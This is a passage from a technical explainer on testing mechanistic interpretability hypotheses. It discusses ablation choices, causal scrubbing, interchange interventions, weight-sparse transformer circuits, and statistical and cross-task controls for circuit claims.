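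- **Different questions.** The circuit omits something that is the same on every prompt, such as the positions in X-Proportion. It correctly describes how the network handles what varies.
- **Damage from the intervention.** The zeros put later layers into a state that they don't reach in normal operation, and the low score reflects this.
- **A fragile circuit.** The selected components do the task only when they receive particular inputs from outside, so the high score under resampling is misleading.

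The researcher can replace the zeros with each component's average at each position. If the score recovers, she can largely rule out a circuit that needs information about the individual prompt. But she can't yet tell whether the zeros lowered the score by removing constant information or by pushing later layers out of their normal range, because the averages reverse both effects.

She can tell these apart by inserting a typical but wrong constant, such as the average from a different position. In X-Proportion, this makes the head average the wrong marks, so the output is still wrong. A score that recovers only with the right value points to missing information. If the later layers only need a large enough value, as with the invented component P, any typical constant restores the score, which points to damage.

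Measuring how far an intervention moves the network from its normal activations is less helpful. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention cause such shifts. A shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, or "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour in a way the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a measure of distance doesn't distinguish the two cases, and that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

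An intervention can raise a circuit's score as well as lower it. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept only a selected set of heads in Llama-3B and zeroed all the others. On several languages, a comparison set called "Near-zero" retained more accuracy than the proposed circuit, even though removing the Near-zero heads did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by silencing some that interfere with the task.

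Researchers should also compare the damage from an intervention with the damage from ablating other components. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applied zero ablation to single heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. Five heads chosen on one set of prompts had a larger effect on new prompts than random heads or heads from the same layers, so zeroing just any head would probably not have done as much harm. But the evidence that the effect was specific to copying was not robust, so the heads may matter to the network more generally.

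To look for a fragile circuit, a researcher can keep the ablation fixed and vary the prompts that supply the replacements. A fragile circuit's score should vary widely from one replacement prompt to the next, while the score of a circuit that lacks only constant information should hardly change. The researcher can then restore signals from outside the circuit one at a time. If the circuit recovers only when it gets the signal from the current prompt, it probably omits a part that carries information about that prompt. If a signal from any similar prompt works, the circuit needs only normal background activity. Geng and colleagues restored only signals from the current prompt, and they acknowledge that these may supply information that the circuit wouldn't compute on its own.

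The test prompts should also vary. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that making attention uniform across tokens reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.6% on data like the training data, but substantially on unfamiliar data. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The paper suggests that backup circuits may compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. A circuit that passes under every ablation on a narrow set of prompts could therefore still fail on unfamiliar ones.

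### When agreement makes a stronger test

Agreement across ablations is most informative when the ablations are expected to go wrong in different ways. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that was shown sums in which every answer was one too high, and that continued the pattern. Researchers then ablated a group of attention heads using zeros, averages from ordinary sums, and replacements specific to each prompt. In all three cases, the model stopped adding the extra one and gave the ordinary answer every time. A broken network would probably not do ordinary arithmetic perfectly, so damage is an unlikely explanation, and the agreement between the ablations makes it less likely still.

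Agreement between zero and mean ablation means little when a component's average output is close to zero, because the two are then nearly the same experiment. In the earlier invented example, both wrongly suggested that component Q carried information about the answer. Li and Subramani (2026) report in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero and mean ablation support the same conclusions. This agreement is most convincing when the averages are far from zero.

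Agreement between ablations also doesn't reveal an error they all share. Gong and colleagues repeated their search for IOI backup heads with zeros, averages, resampled activations and random noise. With all four, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% to 97% of the time. Ablating heads one at a time did so only 60% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Changing the replacement value didn't fix this, because the name movers were still working when each backup was ablated.

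Geng and colleagues' results show roughly how much errors can overlap, though for measures rather than ablations. On the hand-studied tasks, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference each misranked between 27% and 29% of 15,948 comparisons of discovered circuits. All three were wrong together 1,354 times, compared with about 370 expected if their errors were independent. Some pairs of circuits are probably harder to rank than others, and all three measures come from the same ablated runs. Different ablations of the same circuit on the same prompts share fewer steps than these measures do, but multiplying their error rates would still overstate the strength of the evidence.

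Requiring the ablations to agree can also lead a researcher to reject a correct hypothesis. The X-Proportion circuit without the position edge fails under zero ablation, although it accurately describes how the model handles changes in the characters. Passing every ablation is a reasonable requirement for the broader claim that a circuit contains everything the task needs, including constants, but researchers don't always require it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation, even though early results showed that a test with sampled activations was much harder to pass. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) instead reports how an effect changes with the replacement values, without assuming that one circuit is right under all of them.

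A precise hypothesis can predict where the ablations should disagree, and this can be a more severe test than expecting the same result every time. If X-Proportion uses the edge from the input only for positions, then replacing its activation with one from the same position in another prompt should change nothing, while replacing it with zeros or an activation from a different position should break the output. Someone who wrongly believed that the head averages the marks of all the characters, wherever they are, would expect none of the three replacements to matter, because the head would have no use for positions. Using zeros or an activation from a different position would expose this mistake, but using one from the same position would not.

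## Causal scrubbing and other tests of what components compute

Most ablation and patching experiments test location claims, such as that the name movers matter for IOI. To test a role claim, such as that these heads copy names, a researcher has to turn it into a prediction about an intervention. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a general way to do this in 2022.

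Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by randomly swapping activations throughout it, wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should not change the behaviour. For example, if a component only registers whether a sentence has some property, replacing its activation on one sentence that has the property with its activation on another should leave the behaviour unchanged.

### Two graphs and a map

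A hypothesis in this method has three parts:

- the graph of the network, *G*
- a simpler graph, *I*, called the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand
- a map that pairs each node of *I* with a node of *G* and preserves the connections between them.

Under the hypothesis, any part of *G* that the map leaves out is unimportant for the behaviour. The map only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify which activation stands for "true" and which for "false".

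In Chan and colleagues' small example, a network receives three numbers and has to output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either condition holds, while C and the third number are unimportant.

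The hypothesis allows two kinds of swap. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. The hypothesis treats C, and the second and third numbers that A reads, as unimportant, so their values can come from any input.

### The algorithm by hand

The algorithm works backwards from the output. In this example, the reference input is (5, 1, 7), for which the correct answer is "true". The numbers drawn below are invented.

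1. D represents "either number is above 3", which is true of the reference. Draw a random input for which it is also true, say (2, 9, 6).
2. A represents "the first number is above 3", which is false for (2, 9, 6). Draw another input for which it is false, say (1, 8, 0). A receives 1 as its first number, and its other two numbers come from a random input.
3. B represents "the second number is above 3", which is true for (2, 9, 6). Draw another input for which it is true, say (0, 4, 3). B receives 4 as its second number and random values for the other two.
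4. Run C on a random input.
5. Let D compute its output from these three activations, and compare the result with the right answer for the reference.

If the hypothesis is correct, A gives false, B gives true and D gives true. The answer is still right, although none of the numbers came from the reference input. The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results.

Now suppose she has confused A with B and believes A checks the second number. She may then replace A's activation on (5, 1, 7) with its activation on (2, 0, 4), because neither second number is above 3. But A really checks the first number, so its output changes from true to false. B's output was already false, so D now gives the wrong answer, which reveals her mistake. A different draw, such as (8, 0, 4), would have left the answer unchanged, so the test needs many draws.

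The test is better at exposing large errors in a hypothesis than small ones. If every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, the network is right every time under the correct hypothesis. Under a hypothesis that confuses A with B, it is right 73% of the time, the same as if its answers were matched to the wrong inputs at random. Under a hypothesis that puts the threshold at 4 instead of 3, it is still right 88% of the time. Chan and colleagues also found in practice that the score falls only a little when the proposed property is closely correlated with the one the network really uses.

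Causal scrubbing provably randomises as much as the hypothesis permits. Each node of the interpretation still receives each combination of values as often as it would on ordinary inputs, and everything else is as random as possible. Researchers therefore don't have to design the ablations themselves, so they have one less opportunity to choose, even unintentionally, ablations that favour their hypothesis.

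### The argument for resampling

Chan and colleagues defend resampling by arguing that when researchers call a component unimportant, they usually mean that the network's behaviour may depend on the usual range of the component's activations but not on which input produced the current one. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the usual range and breaks the connection with the input. The stronger claim would be that nothing in the network uses the activation. If that were true, researchers could replace the activation with an enormous number and see no effect, but doing so would break almost any network.

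Replacing a module's activations with zeros or their mean creates a slightly different network. Suppose a network that estimates some quantity gives higher estimates when an irrelevant module is held at its average. Mean ablation then makes the module look useful on data where the network's estimates are already too high, and harmful where they are too low. Using random activations from other inputs avoids both errors.

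Their other example is a network that normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned, through training with dropout, to use M3 when M2 is switched off. If M2's average output is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over and M2 seems irrelevant. Resampling makes M2 carry the wrong information while it still appears active, so performance falls.

This example depends on a backup component that responds when another component's output is missing. McGrath and colleagues, and Rushing and Nanda, all found self-repair under resample ablation, so resampling doesn't reliably prevent compensation. The argument about what a hypothesis means is stronger. Under a hypothesis that a component carries no relevant information, false information from that component should do no harm. This argument doesn't cover hypotheses about constants, such as the position information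 in X-Proportion.

### A network that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, reading from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier work had suggested that the network checks these two conditions separately. In this account, a head in the first layer computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end. MLP blocks use these proportions to compute whether each check passes or fails. Two later heads (the "count heads") then carry the result of the total count check, and a third (the "horizon head") carries whether any position failed.

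They measured success by the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (*L* random − *L* scrubbed) / (*L* random − *L* model)

*L* is the network's average loss, which is 0.0003 for the unaltered network. *L* random, here 4.30, is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not raise the average loss, and 0% means that scrubbing raised it to *L* random.

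| Version of the hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count heads check the total, horizon head checks the positions | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with the count heads' information traced to the first-layer head | 88% | 87% |
| Improved count heads, with the horizon head's input split by position | 77% | 85% |
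| The same, with a more accurate formula for the proportion | 84% | 88% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 72% | 82% |

These percentages overstate how well the hypothesis does. About 26% of the strings are balanced, and giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would produce a loss of about 0.57, which counts as 87% recovered. The first version of the hypothesis, with a loss of 0.52, does only slightly better, and the combined version, at 1.22, does much worse. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain the network's own predictions, and they describe the percentage as an aid to comparison rather than a meaningful fraction. The accuracies are easier to interpret. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time, so even the combined version retains some information about the strings.

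Comparing versions is more informative than any single score. The account of the count heads was wrong, but this became clear only when a better version raised the score from 88% to 93%, after the loss on balanced strings had fallen from 1.31 to 0.65.

Another comparison tested the first-layer head. The version that traced the count heads' information to this head recovered 88%, but the network still recovered 84% when Chan and colleagues replaced the head's output on those routes with its output on a random string. They call the difference significant, so the head does contribute. But the 88% alone was weak evidence that the head mattered there, because a mistaken claim about its role on these routes would have lowered the score by at most about four points.

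The horizon head shows how severe causal scrubbing can be. Its input was sampled separately at every position, so one replacement that looked like a failure was enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". With up to 40 independent draws, this happened often, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Changing the formula for the proportion helped, because the first-layer head also pays a little attention to earlier parentheses.

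Chan and colleagues made the 77% version more specific by splitting the input at each position into parts and sampling these separately. This should have made the test harder, but the score rose to 84% because mixing parts from different strings diluted the misleading signals. They reject the higher score because the same hypothesis also allows the parts to come from a single string, and sampling them that way gives the original 77%.

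### Induction heads

The second study concerns induction heads in a two-layer language model with attention heads but no MLP blocks. If a text contains "Dursley" and later "Durs", an induction head attends to the token after the first "Durs" and predicts "ley". In the standard account, it finds that token using a previous-token head in the first layer, as in the IOI circuit.

An attention head takes three kinds of input. It compares a *query* from the current position with *keys* from earlier positions to decide where to attend, then copies *values* from the positions it attends to. In the standard account, the queries and values come directly from the tokens and the keys come from the previous-token head. Chan and colleagues scrubbed everything else that feeds each input, first separately and then together.

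| Version of the hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
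| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The scale here differs from the one for parentheses. 0% is the loss when only the two induction heads run on a different text (0.213), and 100% is the network's normal loss (0.160). The 89% is therefore a share of what these two heads contribute, on tokens selected because induction helps with them, so it can't be compared with the 72% for the parenthesis checker.

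The standard account failed badly. Chan and colleagues report that some of the researchers who first described induction heads had expected a score roughly that low. The test can therefore reject a respected and partly correct explanation. In each row, the combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36). If that pattern held more widely, a hypothesis with ten parts that each recovered 95% would recover only about 60% overall.

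The 91% version is less informative than the 89% one because it leaves whole heads alone without specifying what they do. The last version fills in some of what was left unspecified, for example by including the claim that the previous-token head behaves unusually after "a" or "an" and around certain quotation marks. Chan and colleagues used the scores to decide what to add, so part of the rise from 35% to 89% may reflect selection.

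Most of this study still concerns location. The nodes in its interpretation pass on whatever they receive, so the hypotheses identify which routes matter but rarely specify that two different inputs are interchangeable for a component. Scrubbing then amounts to resample ablation of the other routes. The parenthesis study tests claims about components' roles more directly.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

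Scrubbing tests whether the network treats certain inputs alike, but not what values it computes. In the example with three numbers, suppose a researcher claims that D computes "neither number is above 3". Her claim is wrong for every input, but it divides the inputs into the same two groups as the correct claim, so the algorithm makes the same swaps and the score is perfect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is too weak to rule out every incorrect hypothesis, though they consider it strong enough to be meaningful.

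A researcher can test some claims about values by rewriting the network. Chan and colleagues had a formula that predicts the activation of the parenthesis checker's first-layer head from the proportion of opening parentheses. They split the real activation into the prediction and an error term, then resampled the error from unrelated strings. The score stayed at 88%, so the formula captured about as much as the head's full output along this route. Such rewrites leave the network's outputs unchanged, but Chan and colleagues regard them as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. A researcher could, for example, rewrite the whole network as a table of inputs and outputs, and testing a hypothesis about the table would reveal nothing about the mechanism.

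Vague hypotheses also pass easily. If a researcher treats the whole parenthesis checker as a single node that computes whether the string is balanced, she recovers 100% and explains nothing. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses but have no agreed way to measure specificity. They suggest limiting how much randomness each hypothesis may rule out. Until there is an agreed measure of specificity, a score means little unless the researcher also reports how much the hypothesis allowed her to swap.

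Errors can cancel, as they can in faithfulness scores. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right answer's logit, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head accounts for the total exactly but misses two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare. They don't expect it when the measure is loss on data like the training data, because a component that only did harm would be unlikely to survive training. But they warn that it could happen if researchers keep adding helpful components to a hypothesis until the score looks right. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit show that this is a real risk.

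A hypothesis can even add information that the network doesn't have. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a network is asked for one bit of a scrambled number, which it can't compute. On easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. On hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it gives no answer and gets 0. It averages 0.25 points. Suppose a researcher claims that the network computes the right answer on hard rounds. The algorithm then looks for inputs with the same claimed output, and half of the time it replaces a hard input with an easy one on which the network happened to guess the hard input's right answer. The scrubbed network averages 2.6 points because the right answers were used to choose the replacements. A score so far above the real one would arouse suspicion, but a smaller gain of this kind could hide the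 loss caused by a missing component.

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose letting an adversary add restrictions to a hypothesis. If a small addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis has left out something important. In the guessing game, the adversary would allow swaps only between rounds of the same difficulty, and the average would return to 0.25. The procedure is not yet complete, because an adversary may want to divide the network in a way that can't be combined with the original hypothesis, and they don't know how to resolve such conflicts. They also doubt that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. They still recommend causal scrubbing as the default test in the absence of alternatives, alongside other tests such as predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

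The amount of computation is also an obstacle, because the algorithm samples new inputs along every route through the interpretation, and the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. If ten layers each have three important nodes, and every node takes input from all three in the previous layer, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes for each reference input. The published studies used two- and three-layer networks, where the number of routes stays manageable. Testing a detailed hypothesis about a deep network would require restricting the sampling, and each restriction reduces what the test can detect.

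### Predicting the effect of a swap

Interchange interventions come from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces this kind of analysis to a 2020 study of transformers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues then developed the theory and extended the method to computer vision.

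The test uses the same two graphs and map, but it also runs the interpretation. For example, the base input could be (1, 2, 9), for which the right answer is "false", and the source input could be (8, 0, 4).

1. Run the interpretation on the base, but set "the first number is above 3" to its value on the source, which is true. The interpretation's answer becomes "true".
2. Run the network on the base, with A's activation replaced by its activation on the source.
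3. Check whether the network also answers "true".

The score is the share of these swaps for which the two answers match. Causal scrubbing swaps activations only between inputs that should be equivalent, so it always predicts that nothing will change. An interchange intervention can also use inputs that differ, and it predicts what the change will be.

This test can refute hypotheses that scrubbing can't. The claim that D computes "neither number is above 3" fails because that interpretation gives the wrong answer even without a swap. Less obviously, the test can refute a hypothesis that gives a role to an unused component. Suppose B checks both numbers by itself and D ignores A, but a researcher claims that A checks the first number, B checks both and D combines them. Scrubbing gives her hypothesis a perfect score, since swapping A's unused activation doesn't change the output. In the experiment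 above, her hypothesis predicts "true" but the network still outputs "false".

Scrubbing tests what a hypothesis leaves out more strictly than a basic interchange intervention does. In the basic intervention, components outside the map still receive the base input and may help produce the right answer. Scrubbing replaces their activations with random ones.

A network may also fail an interchange test even though it has the hypothesized structure. According to the Stanford AI Lab page, researchers have to choose which variables to pair with which components, and a bad choice can miss the structure. Searching for a good pairing creates the opposite risk, because almost any network can pass if the map between variables and components is flexible enough.

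Nils Palumbo and colleagues proposed a stricter standard at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their axioms for a valid interpretation require translations in both directions between the network's activations and the interpretation's values. At each stage, translating the network's activation should give the value that the interpretation computes. Translating the interpretation's value into an activation and inserting it into the network should leave the final output almost unchanged.

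These axioms can refute a claim about how a component encodes its result. Suppose A outputs −1 if the first number is above 3 and +1 otherwise, and a researcher believes the reverse. Causal scrubbing can't detect her mistake, because she groups the inputs correctly. An interchange intervention can't either, because it copies A's real activations without interpreting them. Under the axioms, she would have to insert +1 for a number above 3, and the network would respond as if the number were 3 or less. Checking every stage can also reveal two errors that cancel before the output. However, the axioms require a much more complete hypothesis, and many circuit hypotheses don't specify what the activations should be.

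### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Claims about what a component does are hard to state precisely when each neuron has thousands of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) therefore trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. On average, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models with the same training loss. The string-closing circuit had 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe individually.

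The researchers validated these circuits by replacing the value of every node outside them with its average over the training data, and confirmed that removing a circuit ruined performance. They acknowledge that the circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, which they say has two requirements. Values with the same meaning should be interchangeable, and setting an irrelevant node to any value it takes in training should not hurt performance.

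For the first requirement, they forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This often worked, though the results were noisy. It failed for some nodes for understandable reasons. One node takes three values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, so describing it with two is wrong. The second requirement is the test with sampled activations, which they had found much harder to pass than mean ablation.

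They defend mean ablation by arguing that an unusual average should hurt a circuit more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make an explanation look better than it is. The IOI circuit found by Edge Pruning gives some reason for doubt, since it scored far higher under mean ablation than under resampling. Mean ablation could also make the sparse circuits look better than they are, because the search chose their nodes for doing well under it.

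Patching between paired prompts was an even easier test to pass, and it missed part of a mechanism. In one task, the code sets a variable to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later choose between ".add" and "+=" after the variable's name. The two prompts in a pair differ only in that first value, so they share a variable name, which changes from pair to pair. Part of the circuit copies the name to the last token. When the researchers patched between paired prompts, this part received the name it already had, so the test could not detect when a circuit omitted this part. A random replacement from another pair would usually bring in the wrong name. Mean ablation would also remove the particular name, and the researchers found that it led to more complete circuits.

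Their best evidence for a claim about what a component does came from predicting the model's errors. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one model seems to average a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compare the result with a threshold. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make it close two when only one is needed. Both predictions held, the first in the complete model with no ablation. A model that kept an exact count would not be expected to make these particular mistakes.

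Small models might also struggle with long lists for unrelated reasons, and ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same error. But the sparse model's failures closely followed the strength of the averaged signal, which general difficulty with long inputs would not explain.

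## Statistical tests and control circuits

The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness is hard to judge without knowing how a wrong circuit would score. Shi and colleagues turned claims about circuits into five statistical tests that provide such comparisons. They tested six circuits, two of them from compiled Tracr models, where the correct circuit is known. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained transformers: the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and for Python docstrings in much smaller models.

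### Five null hypotheses

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the researcher keeps unless the data would be very unlikely if the claim were true. Here "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Comparison set | To pass, the researcher must |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40% to 60% of prompts | The full network | Keep the null |
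| Independence | The complement's scores are unrelated to the full network's | The same scores, shuffled among prompts | Keep the null |
| Minimality | Removing this edge matters more than removing 90% of superfluous edges | Edges from randomly added paths | Keep the null for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | Random circuits of a chosen size | Reject the null |
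| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Random circuits from the complement or the whole network | Reject the null |

The minimality test compares the circuit's original edges with superfluous ones added on purpose. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. An original edge counts as superfluous if its effect clearly fails to exceed 90% of these changes. Unlike Wang and colleagues' version of minimality, this test doesn't require the researcher to choose a set *K*.

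A circuit passes the equivalence, independence and minimality tests unless the researcher finds strong evidence against it, but it needs strong evidence in its favour to pass the other two.

### Beating random circuits

For the sufficiency test, Shi and colleagues draw 100 random circuits, building each from complete paths between the network's input and output. They count how many are less faithful than the candidate circuit.

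If the candidate's true win rate were exactly 90%, it would win at least 95 comparisons 5.8% of the time and at least 96 comparisons 2.4% of the time. Only the second figure is below 5%, so the candidate needs 96 wins to pass.

If the candidate circuit is itself a random draw, it is equally likely to finish in any of the 101 places in the ranking. Only five of those places correspond to 96 or more wins, so it would pass about 5% of the time (5/101). The test is therefore severe against the alternative that the circuit is an ordinary random one. A failure is harder to interpret, because a circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits reaches 96 wins only 44% of the time.

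The test's difficulty depends on the size of the random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits did significantly better than random circuits with 30% of their network's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits did so even against random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every random circuit of that size would lack something important. If a random circuit included each edge independently with a probability of 90%, it would contain all of 50 particular edges only 0.5% of the time.

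Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to make a sharper prediction. If a circuit contains exactly the components that matter, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only when it includes the entire circuit. They tested random circuits of increasing size, comparing how often they matched the original circuit's faithfulness with how often they included all of it. The induction circuit fitted the prediction better than the docstring circuit.

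All four discovered circuits passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from their complements. The test is harder to pass when the random circuits come from the whole network, because they can then include some of the candidate circuit's edges. The docstring circuit failed this version.

In this test, removing the whole network unexpectedly did less damage than removing the IOI or greater-than circuit. The minimality results count against one possible explanation, that every edge in these circuits is essential and a large random removal is therefore bound to hit one and do comparable damage. Both circuits contained many nonessential edges.

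### Passing by keeping the null

A circuit passes the independence test if its *p*-value, the probability of seeing a relation at least as strong by chance, is above 0.05.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it outscores the network | Independence *p*-value | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Not tested | 1.000 | Yes |
| Tracr, reversal | Not tested | 1.000 | Yes |
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
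| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-than | 7% | 0.000 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, and only the induction circuit passed the independence test. The main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from the added ones. A tick in the paper's summary table marks a pass, as the text and *p*-values show, although the caption defines it as a rejected null hypothesis.

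Failing to reject a null hypothesis can be weak evidence for it. Suppose a researcher runs the equivalence test on only 20 prompts, and the circuit's true win rate is 70%. The null hypothesis is false, since the permitted range is 40% to 60%. But a circuit at the edge of that range, with a true rate of 60%, would win at least 16 times out of 20 in 5.1% of cases and at least 17 times in 1.6%. The researcher can therefore reject equivalence only if the circuit wins at least 17 times or at most three. A circuit with a true rate of 70% would pass this test 89% of the time, and would still pass about 37% of the time with 100 prompts.

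A false hypothesis is more likely to pass the equivalence and independence tests when researchers collect less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference (a Type II error). This omission weakens the evidence for the hypotheses that passed, but not the evidence against those that failed, because the tests did find a difference in those cases.

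The equivalence test counts wins and ignores their size, so more prompts would not fix every problem with it. The invented circuit whose large errors cancelled in the faithfulness formula would pass this test too, because it beats the network on exactly half of the prompts. A perfect copy of the network ties on every prompt and never wins, which the equivalence test's formula would treat as a failure. The compiled circuits are perfect copies in this sense, so Shi and colleagues counted them as passing without running the test.

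The induction circuit's pass on the independence test is also hard to interpret. The measured dependence between the network's scores and the complement's rounded to 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, but it was statistically significant only for IOI and docstring. The induction data set had 40 passages of text, and the amount of data may account for some of that difference. The test can also miss a complement that does the task by itself. If the complement had a logit difference of 3 on every prompt, its scores would be independent of the network's because they would not vary.

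The minimality test is more sensitive because Shi and colleagues compared each edge of the IOI and greater-than circuits with 10,000 added edges. With that many comparisons, an edge whose effect was larger than those of only 88% of the added edges would almost certainly count as superfluous, even after a correction for testing a thousand edges. But the test removes edges one at a time, so, as with EAP, both inputs to an OR gate can count as superfluous.

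Shi and colleagues therefore also removed edges cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The greater-than circuit kept the same faithfulness after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. Those edges were not needed as a group, at least for faithfulness on these prompts. They could still include backups that matter only after further ablation.

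### Another task's circuit as the control

Ablating a circuit can do far more damage than ablating a random set of edges simply because the network needs that circuit for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this by ablating the circuits of other tasks. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a science quiz. Their five models had two to four billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

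For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. They used two scoring methods related to edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and RelP computes the gradient with modified rules. They then repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons as the units.

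The first control was a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same number of each type. On 200 new examples per task, zero-ablating the EAP-IG circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating the control did, by an average of 56% of the original accuracy. For the RelP circuits, the average difference was 11%. A researcher who used only this control would conclude that the EAP-IG circuits were highly important for their tasks.

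The second control removes most of that impression. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the others lowered it by 58 on average, the gap would be 2 points.

| Circuit units and method | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
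|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The result also held under mean ablation, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of zero ablation.

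A small gap could also arise if both ablations broke the model, since accuracy can't fall below zero. Li and Subramani's next experiment partly addresses this. They used stricter circuits, containing only components that appeared in every example, and separated the components two circuits shared from those only one contained. Ablating the components unique to one task's circuit mostly hurt the other tasks as much as that task. The exception was addition, where ablating the unique components cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

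The neuron circuits were far more specific, but a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. For heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 89% with EAP-IG and 78% with RelP. Li and Subramani call this property consistency, and neither level of detail gave both consistency and specificity. In one model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

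High consistency is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mechanism for a task. In one of the Llama models, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Any method that picks out such general-purpose parts will be consistent from one example to the next. Li and Subramani point out that this sharing may reflect how the models really work. If so, the circuit does identify parts that addition needs, but calling it "the addition circuit" wrongly suggests that those parts are specialised for addition.

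The two discovery methods also found largely different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (0.16 for neurons), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An EAP-IG circuit for addition thus tends to overlap more with an EAP-IG circuit for a science quiz than with a RelP circuit for addition.

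### How much discovered circuits vary

Even a single method can return different circuits for the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models. They bootstrapped 100 data sets by sampling prompts from the original with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each.

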